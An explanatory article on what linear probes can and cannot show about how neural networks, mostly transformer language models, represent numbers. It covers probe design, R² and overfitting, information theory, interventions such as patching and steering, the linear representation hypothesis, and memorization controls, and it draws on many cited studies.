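# What linear probes can and cannot show about where a neural network represents a number

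## What a linear probe is and which claims it is used to support

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a property of a neural network's input from the network's internal values. Training the probe does not change the network. The property can be a number, such as how many cats a passage mentions, which the probe estimates from the values the network computed while processing the passage. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed lists of values that stand for words in a language model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a classifier to every layer of several image-recognition networks. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the model.

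Researchers do not always agree on what a probe's score measures. Belinkov found that they interpreted a good score as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these words.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of values and produces another list, called a hidden state or activation. Most networks in the counting literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate hidden state for each token position at each layer. Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and 4,096 values in each hidden state. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,600 hidden states, and a researcher has to choose which of them to probe.

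Two components change the hidden state within a layer. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network in its own right, then transforms each position separately. Neither replaces what was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

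where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the state once attention has added its part. Every hidden state is thus a running sum: the token's embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. This running sum is the residual stream. If layer 2 adds a count to it, the count is still there at layer 12 unless something in between cancels it.

In language models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. The output head, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary (about 152,000 in Qwen3-8B), uses the final hidden state at that position to compute a score for each possible next token. For the model to answer "5", the row for "5" has to give the highest score.

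### The two forms of probe

Counts have an order and a size, so the natural choice is regression. The probe multiplies each value in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

ĉ = w·h + b

Here ĉ is the estimated count, w the list of weights and b the constant. For Qwen3-8B that makes 4,096 weights, which may well exceed the number of prompts in the training data. A regression with so much freedom can fit almost any set of answers, including nonsense. Ridge regression limits the freedom by charging for large weights: it picks the w and b that minimize

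Σ (c_i − w·h_i − b)² + α‖w‖²

where c_i is the true count for prompt i, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The larger α is, the smaller the weights stay. Researchers usually set α by trying several values on data that they keep apart for the purpose.

A probe can instead treat each possible number as a separate category. This multiclass probe has a row of weights for each number and computes softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *RepProbe* (2026), a benchmark on counting repeated actions in video, uses 20 classes, one for each count from 1 to 20. It also argues for keeping probes linear because the model's output head is itself a linear map, so a linear probe on the final hidden state has no more capacity than that head.

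A probe's score is informative only on examples that were not used to fit it, so researchers divide the data into a training set and a test set. This split needs care when some examples closely resemble each other. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses hidden states from long chains of reasoning, and states from the same chain are very similar. It splits the data by question so that no chain appears in both sets.

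For regression the usual score is R², the share of the variance in the true counts that the probe explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(c_i − ĉ_i)² / Σ(c_i − c̄)²

with c̄ the mean count. Perfect prediction gives 1, guessing the mean every time gives 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean gets a negative value. For classification the score is accuracy, the fraction of test examples on which the probe picks the right number. A regression probe can have an accuracy too, if one rounds its estimates to the nearest integer.

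### One experiment, from prompt to curve

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports an experiment of the standard kind. Garcia generated 4,320 prompts, each a short paragraph followed by a question such as "How many cats are in the passage?" The true count was 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12, with 720 prompts for each. The prompts also varied in length, the spacing of the cats, and the number of distractors (dogs and similar animals), and every combination occurred equally often.

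Garcia ran the prompts through Qwen3-8B, saved the hidden states at every layer, and set aside 30 percent of the prompts, about 1,300, for testing. Garcia then trained a separate ridge probe for each layer to predict the count from the hidden states of the remaining 3,000 or so prompts. Most probing papers present a plot of each probe's test score against layer depth as their main result. Over all prompts, Garcia's R² is 0.977 at layer 0, peaks at 0.997 at layer 3, and falls slightly to 0.992 by layer 35, the last. For the prompts that Garcia classes as easy, R² starts much lower, at 0.664, rises to 0.949 at layer 3, and ends at 0.910.

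The probe's estimates can be off by enough to matter even though R² over all prompts is close to 1 at every depth. The six counts have a standard deviation of about 3.8, so an R² of 0.997 corresponds to a typical error of 0.2 cats, while 0.977 corresponds to nearly 0.6, large enough that many estimates would round to the wrong integer. R² also depends on how widely the true counts are spread, so the lower figures for the easy prompts may reflect a narrower range of counts rather than larger errors.

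The choice of hidden state also matters. For this curve, Garcia averaged the hidden states over every position where the passage mentions a cat, which gives a vector that the network doesn't hold at any single position. The averaging itself may account for part of the probe's accuracy. If the state at each mention reflects only how many cats have appeared so far, then with n cats the average of 1, 2, …, n is (n + 1)/2, and a linear probe can convert that to n even if the network never arrived at a total anywhere. The last prompt position is a more common choice. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses the state there at every layer, before the model has generated any tokens, which gives a table of 29 by 2,048 values per question. Garcia also tried this position and reports an R² of at least 0.99 from layer 2 onward. With counts from 1 to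 9, the rounded output of a probe at layer 2 was correct on 96 percent of test prompts.

Garcia's curve is almost flat, but in other studies probe error falls with depth. *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses probes to predict how many tokens a language model has still to write, and their error is high in the early layers, falls through the middle third of the network and then levels off. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the error of probes that identify the object in a picture fell at nearly every step, from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block.

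### Four claims that rest on the same curve

Suppose that a probe at layer 12 predicts the number of cats very well. Authors use that result to support any of four claims:

1. The count is decodable here.
2. The network, not the probe, made it so.
3. The network computed the count here.
4. The network uses the count here.

The score directly measures only decodability, and only for a particular kind of probe and set of test numbers. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) shows that a count can be decodable on one test and not on another. A ridge probe for the length of a list, trained on lists of 3 to 10 items, never gave the right integer for lists of 11 to 15, and its average estimates levelled off at about 9.9. But when the same kind of probe was trained on the same model with only one length left out, such as 12, and the lengths around it kept, it got the missing length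 right more than 70 percent of the time.

It is harder to tell whether a probe's accuracy comes from the network or from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a hidden state preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Their control tasks replace the real answers with random ones to test how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. A linear probe can memorize less than a nonlinear one, but it can still memorize some answers. High accuracy also may not be a result of training the network. When Alain and Bengio put probes into a small digit-recognition network before training it, the probes' error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across the network's random layers.

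A high probe score at layer 12 does not show that the network computed the count there, because whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream remains available to probes at later layers. The network could have finished the count ten layers earlier. A flat curve of scores across layers, like Garcia's, hardly narrows down the location. A steep rise narrows it down more, but something other than counting can also cause one.

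The claim of use concerns what the network does after layer 12, which a probe does not measure. As Belinkov observes, researchers fit the probe to hidden states from an already trained network, without using the network's output. Garcia's probes could read a count from Qwen3-8B's hidden states almost without error, yet the model generated the right answer to such questions only 7.2 percent of the time. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) could recover a count at every depth they probed in six open models, but editing the readable part of the state at the last position left the answers almost entirely unchanged.

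### Why information cannot increase with depth

It is tempting to read a rising curve as a picture of the count gradually arriving in the network. Information theory rules this out, at least for a layer taken as a whole. The mutual information I(A; B) between two quantities is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The data-processing inequality concerns chains X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y. It states that

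I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Each layer of a network computes its hidden states from those of the layer before, so the layers form a chain. If a passage's count is equally likely to be any of six values, the uncertainty about it is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The text determines the count, so the input already contains all 2.6 bits. Later layers can preserve or lose this information but cannot add to it.

Deeper layers can't contain more information about the input than earlier ones, but they often give better probe scores because they change the information's format. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. The file's raw bytes, printed out as code, contain at least as much information as the picture on a screen, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

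A layer can change the format of a number without adding information. Suppose a hidden state consists of two values that place the numbers 0 to 11 around a clock face. Together, the values identify the number exactly, but the best linear regression on them reaches an R² of only about 0.63, because the numbers don't increase steadily in any one direction across the circle. If the next layer spaces the twelve points evenly along a line in numerical order, R² rises to 1, although the layer has added no information. A multiclass linear probe could tell the twelve points apart in both layers, and its accuracy would stay the same, so the shape of a layer-by-layer performance curve depends on the probe as well as on the network.

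Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) make the same point in general terms in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information. When the information becomes easier for a linear model to read, this bound rises towards the true value, even if the true value is falling. The researchers tested this on a speech model by replacing the linear probe with a much stronger one made of all the model's remaining layers, retrained for the task. At every layer where they compared the two, the stronger probe extracted more information about which word a recording contained, so the linear probe had missed information that was present in a form it could not read.

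The inequality covers a layer's hidden states at all positions together, but most probes read only one position, which matters for almost every counting experiment. The question mark at the end of the cat prompt starts with the same embedding whatever the passage contains, so its hidden state contains no information about cats until attention brings some in. A rising curve at a single position can therefore mean that information has arrived from other positions in the network or that its format has changed, and the curve alone can't distinguish the two.

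### Patching, ablation and steering

Researchers test whether a network uses a number by changing its hidden states and checking whether the output changes. They commonly use three kinds of intervention.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, such as a passage with three cats and one with five, and replace a hidden state in the first run with the corresponding state from the second. If the network's answer moves from three towards five, the later layers depend on something in the replaced state.

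Ablation removes a direction from a hidden state h. If that direction is the probe's weight vector w, the new state is h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and the probe returns the same estimate for every input. A change in the network's answer is evidence that it used the information along w. However, Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged answer does not show that the network didn't use this information, since it may have the same information elsewhere.

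Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the network's state h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction may be the probe's weights or the difference between the average states for two groups of inputs. If the network uses the count represented along v, moving the state towards higher counts should raise its answer.

### Four kinds of number

"The number" in a probing study can be any of four things, and what can mislead the probe differs from one to the next.

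When the input contains a written numeral, such as "7" or "seven", the token itself identifies the number, so the network doesn't need to count anything. A probe for the numeral's value can then succeed by learning which token goes with which value, like a lookup table. The natural check is to test the probe on numerals that were not in its training data.

A running count is the number of items so far at some point in the input. It usually rises with position. In a row of identical items, like the sequences that Dai and Fan used, the tenth item always comes later than the ninth, so a probe that reads off position will look as if it reads off the count. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) avoids this by fixing the position. Its probes take the vector of 256 values at, say, the 64th symbol of a random string and estimate how often a particular symbol has occurred up to there, which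 varies from string to string. For the counts of individual symbols, between 99.2 and 100 percent of the estimates were right after rounding. Because each position has its own probe, the result does not show whether the network represents the count in the same way at every position.

The final count is the total over the whole input, the quantity in the cat question. It isn't determined until the last item has appeared, so a probe that predicts it well from an earlier position must be relying on something else, perhaps a regularity in how the prompts were built. For example, longer passages tend to contain more cats, and longer videos more repetitions, so Garcia combined every count with every passage length.

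Numerosity is the number of objects, such as dots, in an image. More dots usually cover more of the image and stand closer together, so a probe could predict their number from total area or density. Distinguishing number from area requires images in which many small dots cover less total area than a few large ones.

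## The view that a successful probe shows the number is represented

Many researchers take an accurate linear probe as evidence that a network represents the number in question. Alain and Bengio compare a probe to a thermometer, which measures a temperature the room already has. In one experiment, they built a 128-layer network to recognize handwritten digits, far more layers than the task needs, and added a connection that let the input skip the first half. The network learned the task, so its error gave no sign of a problem, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped half.

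The comparison doesn't explain why the probe should be linear, though. The usual reason concerns what the next layer of the network can do.

### What the next layer could read

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, point out that a typical layer is a linear function followed by a nonlinear one. Each unit in the next layer therefore starts with a weighted sum of the hidden state h and computes

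σ(u·h + a)

where u is the unit's list of weights, a is a constant, and σ is a fixed function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into 0.

A linear probe computes w·h + b, which has the same form. If a unit had the probe's weights and constant (u = w and a = b), it would compute the probe's estimate, and since counts are never negative, ReLU would pass that estimate on nearly unchanged. With a = b − 4.5, the unit would become active only when the estimate is above 4.5, so it would detect passages with five or more cats. Attention also begins by multiplying each hidden state by matrices of weights, so it could pick out the count in the same way. (Transformers rescale the hidden state before each of these steps, which complicates the algebra a little.)

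Linear probes have a special status on this view because, if one can recover a count, a single unit in the network needs only a suitable list of weights to respond to that count. The network would generally need extra layers first if only a probe with several layers could recover it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues connect this argument to a broader claim, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of the input as directions in the space of hidden states. A feature here is any property of the input, and each one has its own direction v. The hidden state is the sum

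h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …

where x₁ is the value of the first feature, and so on. If the number of cats is a feature, a passage with five cats should differ from a similar passage with four by one step along the cat direction.

Elhage and colleagues give the next-layer argument as one reason to expect networks to represent features as directions, since later units can easily use a feature that has its own direction. They also argue that weighted sums naturally produce such directions, and that directions may help a network generalize to new cases. If the hypothesis is true for numbers, the network represents a number as a direction, which is the kind of structure a linear probe is designed to find.

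The first known use of the phrase was in 1976, when psychologists applied it to the idea that people place numerical samples along an imaginary number line, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). By the survey's count, 11 new papers used the phrase in 2023 and 447 did in 2025.

The strong form of the hypothesis holds that all features have linear directions, and the weak form holds that some do. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong form, including circular and spiral codes for numbers. The weak form is very hard to refute, because failing to find a linear direction for one feature does not show that other features lack one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location, feature and dataset.

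The choice of feature can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes that sorted the pieces into black and white reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but probes that sorted them into the current player's and the opponent's reached 99 percent. Researchers who study numbers face a similar choice between a number's value and its logarithm. If a network spaces 10, 100 and 1,000 evenly along a line, a linear probe will fit the logarithm well and the value badly.

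Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis in two. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum of feature directions, as in the equation above. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the hidden state recovers each feature. They give an example with two features, "cat" and "happy", in a state of only two values:

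- The network writes "cat" along (½, √3/2) and "happy" along (1, 0).
- The probe for "cat" has weights (0, 2/√3), and the probe for "happy" has weights (1, −1/√3).

If "cat" has the value 3 and "happy" the value 2, the state is about (3.5, 2.6), and the two probes return exactly 3 and 2. But neither probe's weights point in the direction along which the network writes that feature. We can use a probe's weights to read a number even if the network doesn't necessarily store it that way. If we added the "cat" probe's weights to the state, the reading for "happy" would change too.

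Garg and colleagues also prove that representation doesn't guarantee accessibility. Suppose a layer has to store m features, of which at most k are active at once. About k·log(m/k) values are enough if any decoding method is allowed, but linear decoding needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k). A layer can therefore store features as directions and still have too few values for linear probes to read them all accurately. This result is reassuring for the view in this section, because the next-layer argument needs accessibility, which is what a linear probe measures.

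### Early evidence from word embeddings

In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), Wallace, Wang and colleagues tested whether language systems' word vectors contain the values of numerals. They took all the integers in a range such as 0 to 999, shuffled them, trained a probe on 80 percent, and tested it on the other 20 percent. For example, the probe had to estimate 580 from the vector for "580" without having seen that vector in training. They repeated this with five different shuffles.

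The baseline was a random vector for each numeral. A probe can memorize which random vector goes with which training number, but that doesn't help it predict a new number, because the vectors have no pattern. On the range 0 to 999, a linear regression on random vectors had a typical error (root mean square) of 275, about as bad as always guessing the middle of the range. With GloVe, a set of word vectors based on which words occur together in text, the error was 23, or an R² of about 0.99. It was 29 for word2vec, a similar method, and 64 for BERT, an early transformer. GloVe's training never involved the value of any number, so the order of the numerals must have come from the way people use them in text.

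Wallace and colleagues also probed an untrained network that reads numerals character by character. On the same range, a three-layer probe had an error of 9.7 with this network and 13.8 with GloVe. The spelling of a numeral determines its value, and even an untrained network can preserve enough of the spelling for a probe to compute the value. The random-vector baseline rules out pure memorization, but it can't show that the network learned anything about number.

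The probes also failed outside the range of their training data. When Wallace and colleagues trained probes on integers from −500 to 500 and tested them on numbers up to 2,000, the estimates from BERT mostly stayed near the highest training value, and those from word2vec fell as the numbers increased.

### Numbers that the prompt does not contain

A question such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" contains no number. If the hidden state at Popper's name predicts a year, the information must come from what the network learned in training. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied six numeric properties, including birth year, population and elevation. For each, they chose 1,000 well-known people or places and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the name, about 30 percent of the way through Llama 2 13B, an open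 model from Meta. They tried to predict the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct.

They used partial least squares, a form of linear regression that finds a few directions that vary together with the numbers and predicts from those alone. For birth year, seven directions out of a possible 5,120 gave an R² of 0.91. Elevation had an R² of 0.43, and every other property had an R² of at least 0.79. When they shuffled the numbers among the names, or replaced the hidden states with random ones, the method found nothing predictive.

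Heinzerling and Inui then edited the hidden states along these directions for 100 names not used in the fit, which had some effect on the model's output. Edits along one birth-year direction moved the model's answer for Popper from the correct 1902 up to 2012 and down to 1880. For birth year, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the answer averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean that a larger edit always gives a later year.

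However, the edits were imprecise. Population edits raised the model's answer for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 inhabitants to 7.5 billion. Edits along the birth-year directions also shifted the model's answers about years of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of that may be reasonable, since people born later usually die later, but Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some directions represent large and small quantities in general.

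A direction's accuracy in predicting a number also seems to be a poor guide to how much it affects the answer. Elevation had by far the worst fit of the six properties, but editing along its direction had one of the most regular effects, with a correlation of 0.88.

### The size of a written numeral

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. They gave seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", always with one number in scientific notation. They built 11,200 of these questions from numbers of two to nine digits and used 8,000 for training, 1,600 for choosing settings and 1,600 for testing. At each layer, they trained a ridge probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from the hidden state at its last token.

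For Mistral-7B, the best probe had an R² above 0.998 on both notations together. Half of its estimates were within 2.3 percent of the true value.

The second figure is much stronger evidence than the first. If the values are spread evenly within each length, someone who knew only how many digits a number has could predict its logarithm with an R² of about 0.99, but half of their estimates would be off by more than about 58 percent. In scientific notation, the exponent at the end of the numeral provides nearly as much information. Getting the error down to 2.3 percent requires the leading digits too. The last token of "580" in Mistral-7B is just "0", so attention must have brought information about the 5 and the 8 to that position.

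In an earlier study, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained similar probes on addition questions and found that a number's length affects the probes' estimates. At the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probes gave nearly the same estimate to numbers of the same length. The estimates came close to the true values only at intermediate layers.

Results on real text were weaker. On numerals from scientific papers, with 4,000 training examples, the Mistral-7B probe of Yuchi and colleagues had an R² of only 0.51 and a median error of 19 percent. They suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different parts of the hidden state. The median error is still small enough to distinguish 100 from 200 in most cases.

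Yuchi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which number is larger. Its accuracy across the seven models was between 93.5 and 98.9 percent. When the models answered the question in words, after seeing one example, they were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier was among the most accurate, at 98.4 percent, but the model's own answers were right 50.8 percent of the time. The model chose whichever position had been correct in the example.

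This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the classifier learned from 8,000 labelled questions and the models saw one. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same training questions, their average accuracy rose from 57 to 92 percent. Adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised it to 95 percent, although one of the seven models got slightly worse. Before fine-tuning, the models also answered better where probes on the first three layers worked better. Hidden states that make the comparison easier to read therefore seem to help a model answer. But as Yuchi and colleagues write in their limitations, "Probing reveals representation, not usage," and these results don't show that the model reads the comparison the way the classifier does.

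### What success on held-out examples proves

If a probe predicts a number c well on test examples, then for that model, layer and token position, some weighted sum of the hidden state gives c to within the measured error on inputs like the test inputs. In Mistral-7B, for example, a single weighted sum gives the logarithm of a number, with a median error of 2.3 percent, when the number has two to nine digits and appears in one particular question. This result does not show what happens with longer numbers, other sentences or other layers, and many other sets of weights may work equally well.

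A successful probe is stronger evidence that the network represents the number when the probe is simple, because a larger probe can combine separate pieces of information into a number that the network never put together. Wallace and colleagues found signs of this with BERT, where replacing the linear regression with a three-layer network cut the error on numbers from 0 to 999 from 64 to 29. In the models that Zhu and colleagues studied, a two-layer probe had no clear advantage over a linear one, so there seems to have been little left for a larger probe to work out. Even a linear probe can combine some information. If a hidden state contains the digits 5, 8 and 0 as three separate features, the probe can compute 100 × 5 + 10 × 8 + 0. The next layer could do the same, so the next-layer argument still holds, but it would be hard to justify saying that the network had already represented 580.

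Success on unseen numbers rules out a lookup table, because the hidden states of new numbers have to fit the pattern the probe learned from the training numbers, as GloVe's vectors did and random vectors did not. The test of Yuchi and colleagues is less strict in this respect for short numbers. There are only 90 two-digit integers, and the dataset contains 1,400 pairs of them, so nearly all the two-digit integers in the test questions will also have appeared in training.

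A harder test is to train the probe on one format and apply it to another. The Mistral-7B probe that succeeded on both notations had seen both in training, and such a probe could succeed even if the model had two unrelated codes. For example, if the model encoded the values of ordinary numerals along a direction u and those of scientific ones along a perpendicular direction v, a probe with the weights u + v would read both correctly. A probe trained only on ordinary numerals would learn u and fail on scientific ones. When Yuchi and colleagues tried this test, R² fell to 0.56 for a probe trained on ordinary notation and applied to scientific notation, and to 0.34 in the other direction. The codes seem to overlap only in part, or else the probes relied heavily on details of the format they had seen. Good transfer would have been much better evidence that the model represents the number regardless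 of notation.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that, for simple arithmetic prompts, probes trained on one layer also work well on others. This suggests that the layers encode numbers consistently, though we would expect some transfer anyway because the layers share a residual stream.

### From "could read" to "does read"

The next-layer argument shows that a unit with the right weights would recover the number. Whether the network has such a unit depends on its training. If reading the number at that position never helped the network to predict text, training did not select for those weights.

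Zhu and colleagues found both kinds of case. They pushed Mistral-7B's hidden states along the weights of a probe for the sum, at the end of an addition question and at each token of the answer. The model then gave a larger answer up to 73 percent of the time, which suggests that later layers use something along that direction. Probes could also decode the numbers to be added at every later token of the question, but replacing the hidden states at the words in between had almost no effect on the answer.

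Even at the numeral itself, the model may use different information from what the probe decodes. For the question "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", Zhu and colleagues replaced the layer 8 state at the last digit of 5678 with the corresponding state from 9999. Their probes could decode a number's whole value from the state at its last digit. If the model also took the whole value from that state, its answer should have risen from 6,912 to 11,233. It rose to 6,913, which is the sum of 5679 and 1234, as though only the last digit had changed.

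## The view that the probe may have learned the number itself

Researchers fit a probe's weights to labelled examples, so some of what the probe gets right may come from those examples instead of the network. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest thinking of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

Linear probes can compute little on their own, but they can still produce a number that the network doesn't represent. A probe with enough weights can fit noise. If the same numerals occur in training and testing, it can memorize a value for each one. If a researcher averages hidden states before probing, the averaging may already do most of the counting.

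### Enough weights to fit any answers

A regression probe on a hidden state with d values has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and the constant b. Each training prompt adds one equation that the probe should satisfy:

w·h_i + b = c_i

If there are at most d + 1 prompts, these equations have an exact solution whatever the counts are, as long as the states are in general position (no three on one line, no four in one plane, and so on). With d = 1, a straight line can pass through any two points, and with d = 2, a plane can pass through any three. Garcia trained each Qwen3-8B probe on about 3,000 prompts, fewer than the probe's 4,097 adjustable numbers. Without the ridge penalty, the probes could have matched every training count exactly, and they could have done the same if the counts were replaced with 3,000 dice rolls. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook,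 describes the same effect in ordinary statistics, where a regression with as many predictors as data points has an R² of 1 on its own data even if the predictors are unrelated to the outcome.

With more prompts, a probe can still fit part of the noise. Suppose there are n random labels, and we subtract their mean so that they add up to 0. They then form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. By changing its weights, the probe can produce any set of estimates in a d-dimensional part of that space, and R² is the share of the labels' squared length that falls in this part. Random labels don't favour any dimension, so on average each of the n − 1 dimensions has an equal share, and the probe captures d of them:

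expected training R² = d / (n − 1)

The standard version of BERT has 768 values in each hidden state. With 1,500 prompts and random labels, a probe's training R² would average 768/1,499, or about 0.51. *ExplainIt!* (2019), a paper on a tool for diagnosing faults in computer systems, gives the full distribution of R² when the labels are normally distributed noise. The standard deviation here is about 0.02, so almost any set of random labels would give an R² close to one half.

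The same probe would be useless on new prompts. If the hidden states were normally distributed, its R² there would be about −1, because the weights that fit the training noise add errors to every new estimate. Testing on separate prompts reveals this fitting of noise, and a ridge penalty reduces it. *ExplainIt!* reports simulations with 1,000 data points and 500 predictors, all of them noise. With a small penalty, ridge regression fitted about as much noise as ordinary regression. Cross-validation, which tests the model on each part of the data after fitting it to the rest, selected a very large penalty, and R² fell to nearly 0.

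Dai and Fan had this problem in their counting experiments, where each hidden state had more values than there were counts to learn from. They therefore call the training R² "vacuous" and report only cross-validated scores, which were between 0.94 and 0.999.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) has a more extreme case. Its probes for repeated words had just 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15. A hidden state in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has 2,048 values, so a probe could fit 13 counts exactly in infinitely many ways. Venkatesh fitted each probe to 12 prompts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 13. R² was above 0.99 at every layer after the embeddings.

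At the embeddings, R² was −0.17, which is what a probe without any information should get. All the prompts end in the same token, so the probe can only predict the mean of the 12 training counts. Leaving out a count above or below the mean moves the mean away from it, which makes every error 13/12 as large as it would be with the mean of all 13. R² is then 1 − (13/12)², or −0.17. The test therefore works even with so few prompts, although it can't distinguish the count from the length of the prompt, which grows with every repetition.

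### A stored value for every numeral

Separate test prompts don't help if they contain the same numerals as the training prompts. Suppose a dataset has 1,500 sentences, and each of 100 numerals appears in 15 of them. If the network's state at each numeral were the same in every sentence, the data would contain only 100 different states. A probe with 769 parameters could assign any value to each of them. Its R² on the test sentences would be 1 even if the values were random, because it would have seen every test state in training. This depends on the number of distinct numerals, so adding more sentences with the same ones wouldn't help.

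In a real transformer, the state at "37" changes somewhat with the sentence, so the probe's lookup may be imperfect, but the token is usually still easy to identify from the state. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) describes a "probe" that is only a lookup, with no learned weights. It returns the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new.

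Zhu and colleagues generated 1,000 addition questions for each number length from 2 to 10 digits and used 80 percent for training. If they split the questions randomly, practically every two-digit number in the test questions also appeared in the same position in a training question, as did about 60 percent of the three-digit numbers, under 10 percent of the four-digit numbers, and hardly any of the longer ones. A lookup could therefore have helped with less than a fifth of the test numbers, and it can't explain why the probes also worked on numbers with eight or ten digits.

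*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) proposes measuring memorization directly, as the difference between a probe's accuracy on words that occur in its training data and its accuracy on words that do not. The two sets of words have to be alike in other ways. For numerals, this would mean the same range and the same mix of lengths, since otherwise the difference could arise because one set is harder.

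### Averages that do the counting

A researcher can also put the number into the probe's input, as Garcia may have done by averaging the states at every mention of a cat. If the state at the i-th cat is i·v + r_i, where v is a direction for the running count and r_i is everything else, the average state over k cats is

h̄ = ((k + 1)/2)·v + r̄

A probe with weights 2v/‖v‖² and constant −1 returns k, provided that r̄ has no component along v. With five cats, for example, the running counts average 3, and 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The state at the last cat contains a 5, but only as a running count, and nothing in that state shows that the count is final.

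Averaging over the whole passage is worse, because the probe then works even if the network keeps no running count. If every cat token has a 1 along some direction and every other token has a 0, the average over T tokens is k/T, and for passages of equal length the probe only has to multiply this by T. The embedding of the word "cat" is enough to provide the 1, so the probe would output the right count before the network had combined any tokens.

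Probing a single position avoids both problems. Garcia's probes also succeeded at the last prompt position, so averaging can't explain why the count was decodable there, though it could still have affected the shape of the curve for the averaged states.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang developed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe takes the hidden state for each word and assigns one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Many English words have the same part of speech nearly everywhere they appear, so a probe that identifies the word and has memorized its usual tag can often be right even if the network has represented nothing about grammar.

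For the control task, they gave every word type a random tag. A word type is a word as an item of vocabulary, as opposed to its individual occurrences. If "dog" gets the tag for prepositions, it keeps that tag in every sentence, in training and in testing. They drew the tags at the frequencies of the real ones, so common tags stayed common. Since no rule connects a word to its random tag, a probe has to memorize the tags one by one, and it can do no better than chance on words that are missing from its training data. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

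selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical annotations. The hidden states came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates most transformers. The results, in percent, were:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
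|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear ones can also memorize random labels for most of the vocabulary. The linear probe can memorize many of them too, scoring 71.2 percent on the random labels. Its 97.2 percent on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than it seems, because the probe could have reached much of that accuracy by memorizing. Memorization doesn't necessarily account for 71.2 of those points, since a probe may not need to memorize when a simpler rule is available.

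Results were worse on a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, as an adjective depends on its noun. In the control task, each word type was arbitrarily assigned to point always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which combines the states of two words through one matrix of weights, was right 89.0 percent of the time on the real task and 82.4 percent on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3 and 93.0 percent of the time, a selectivity of −0.7.

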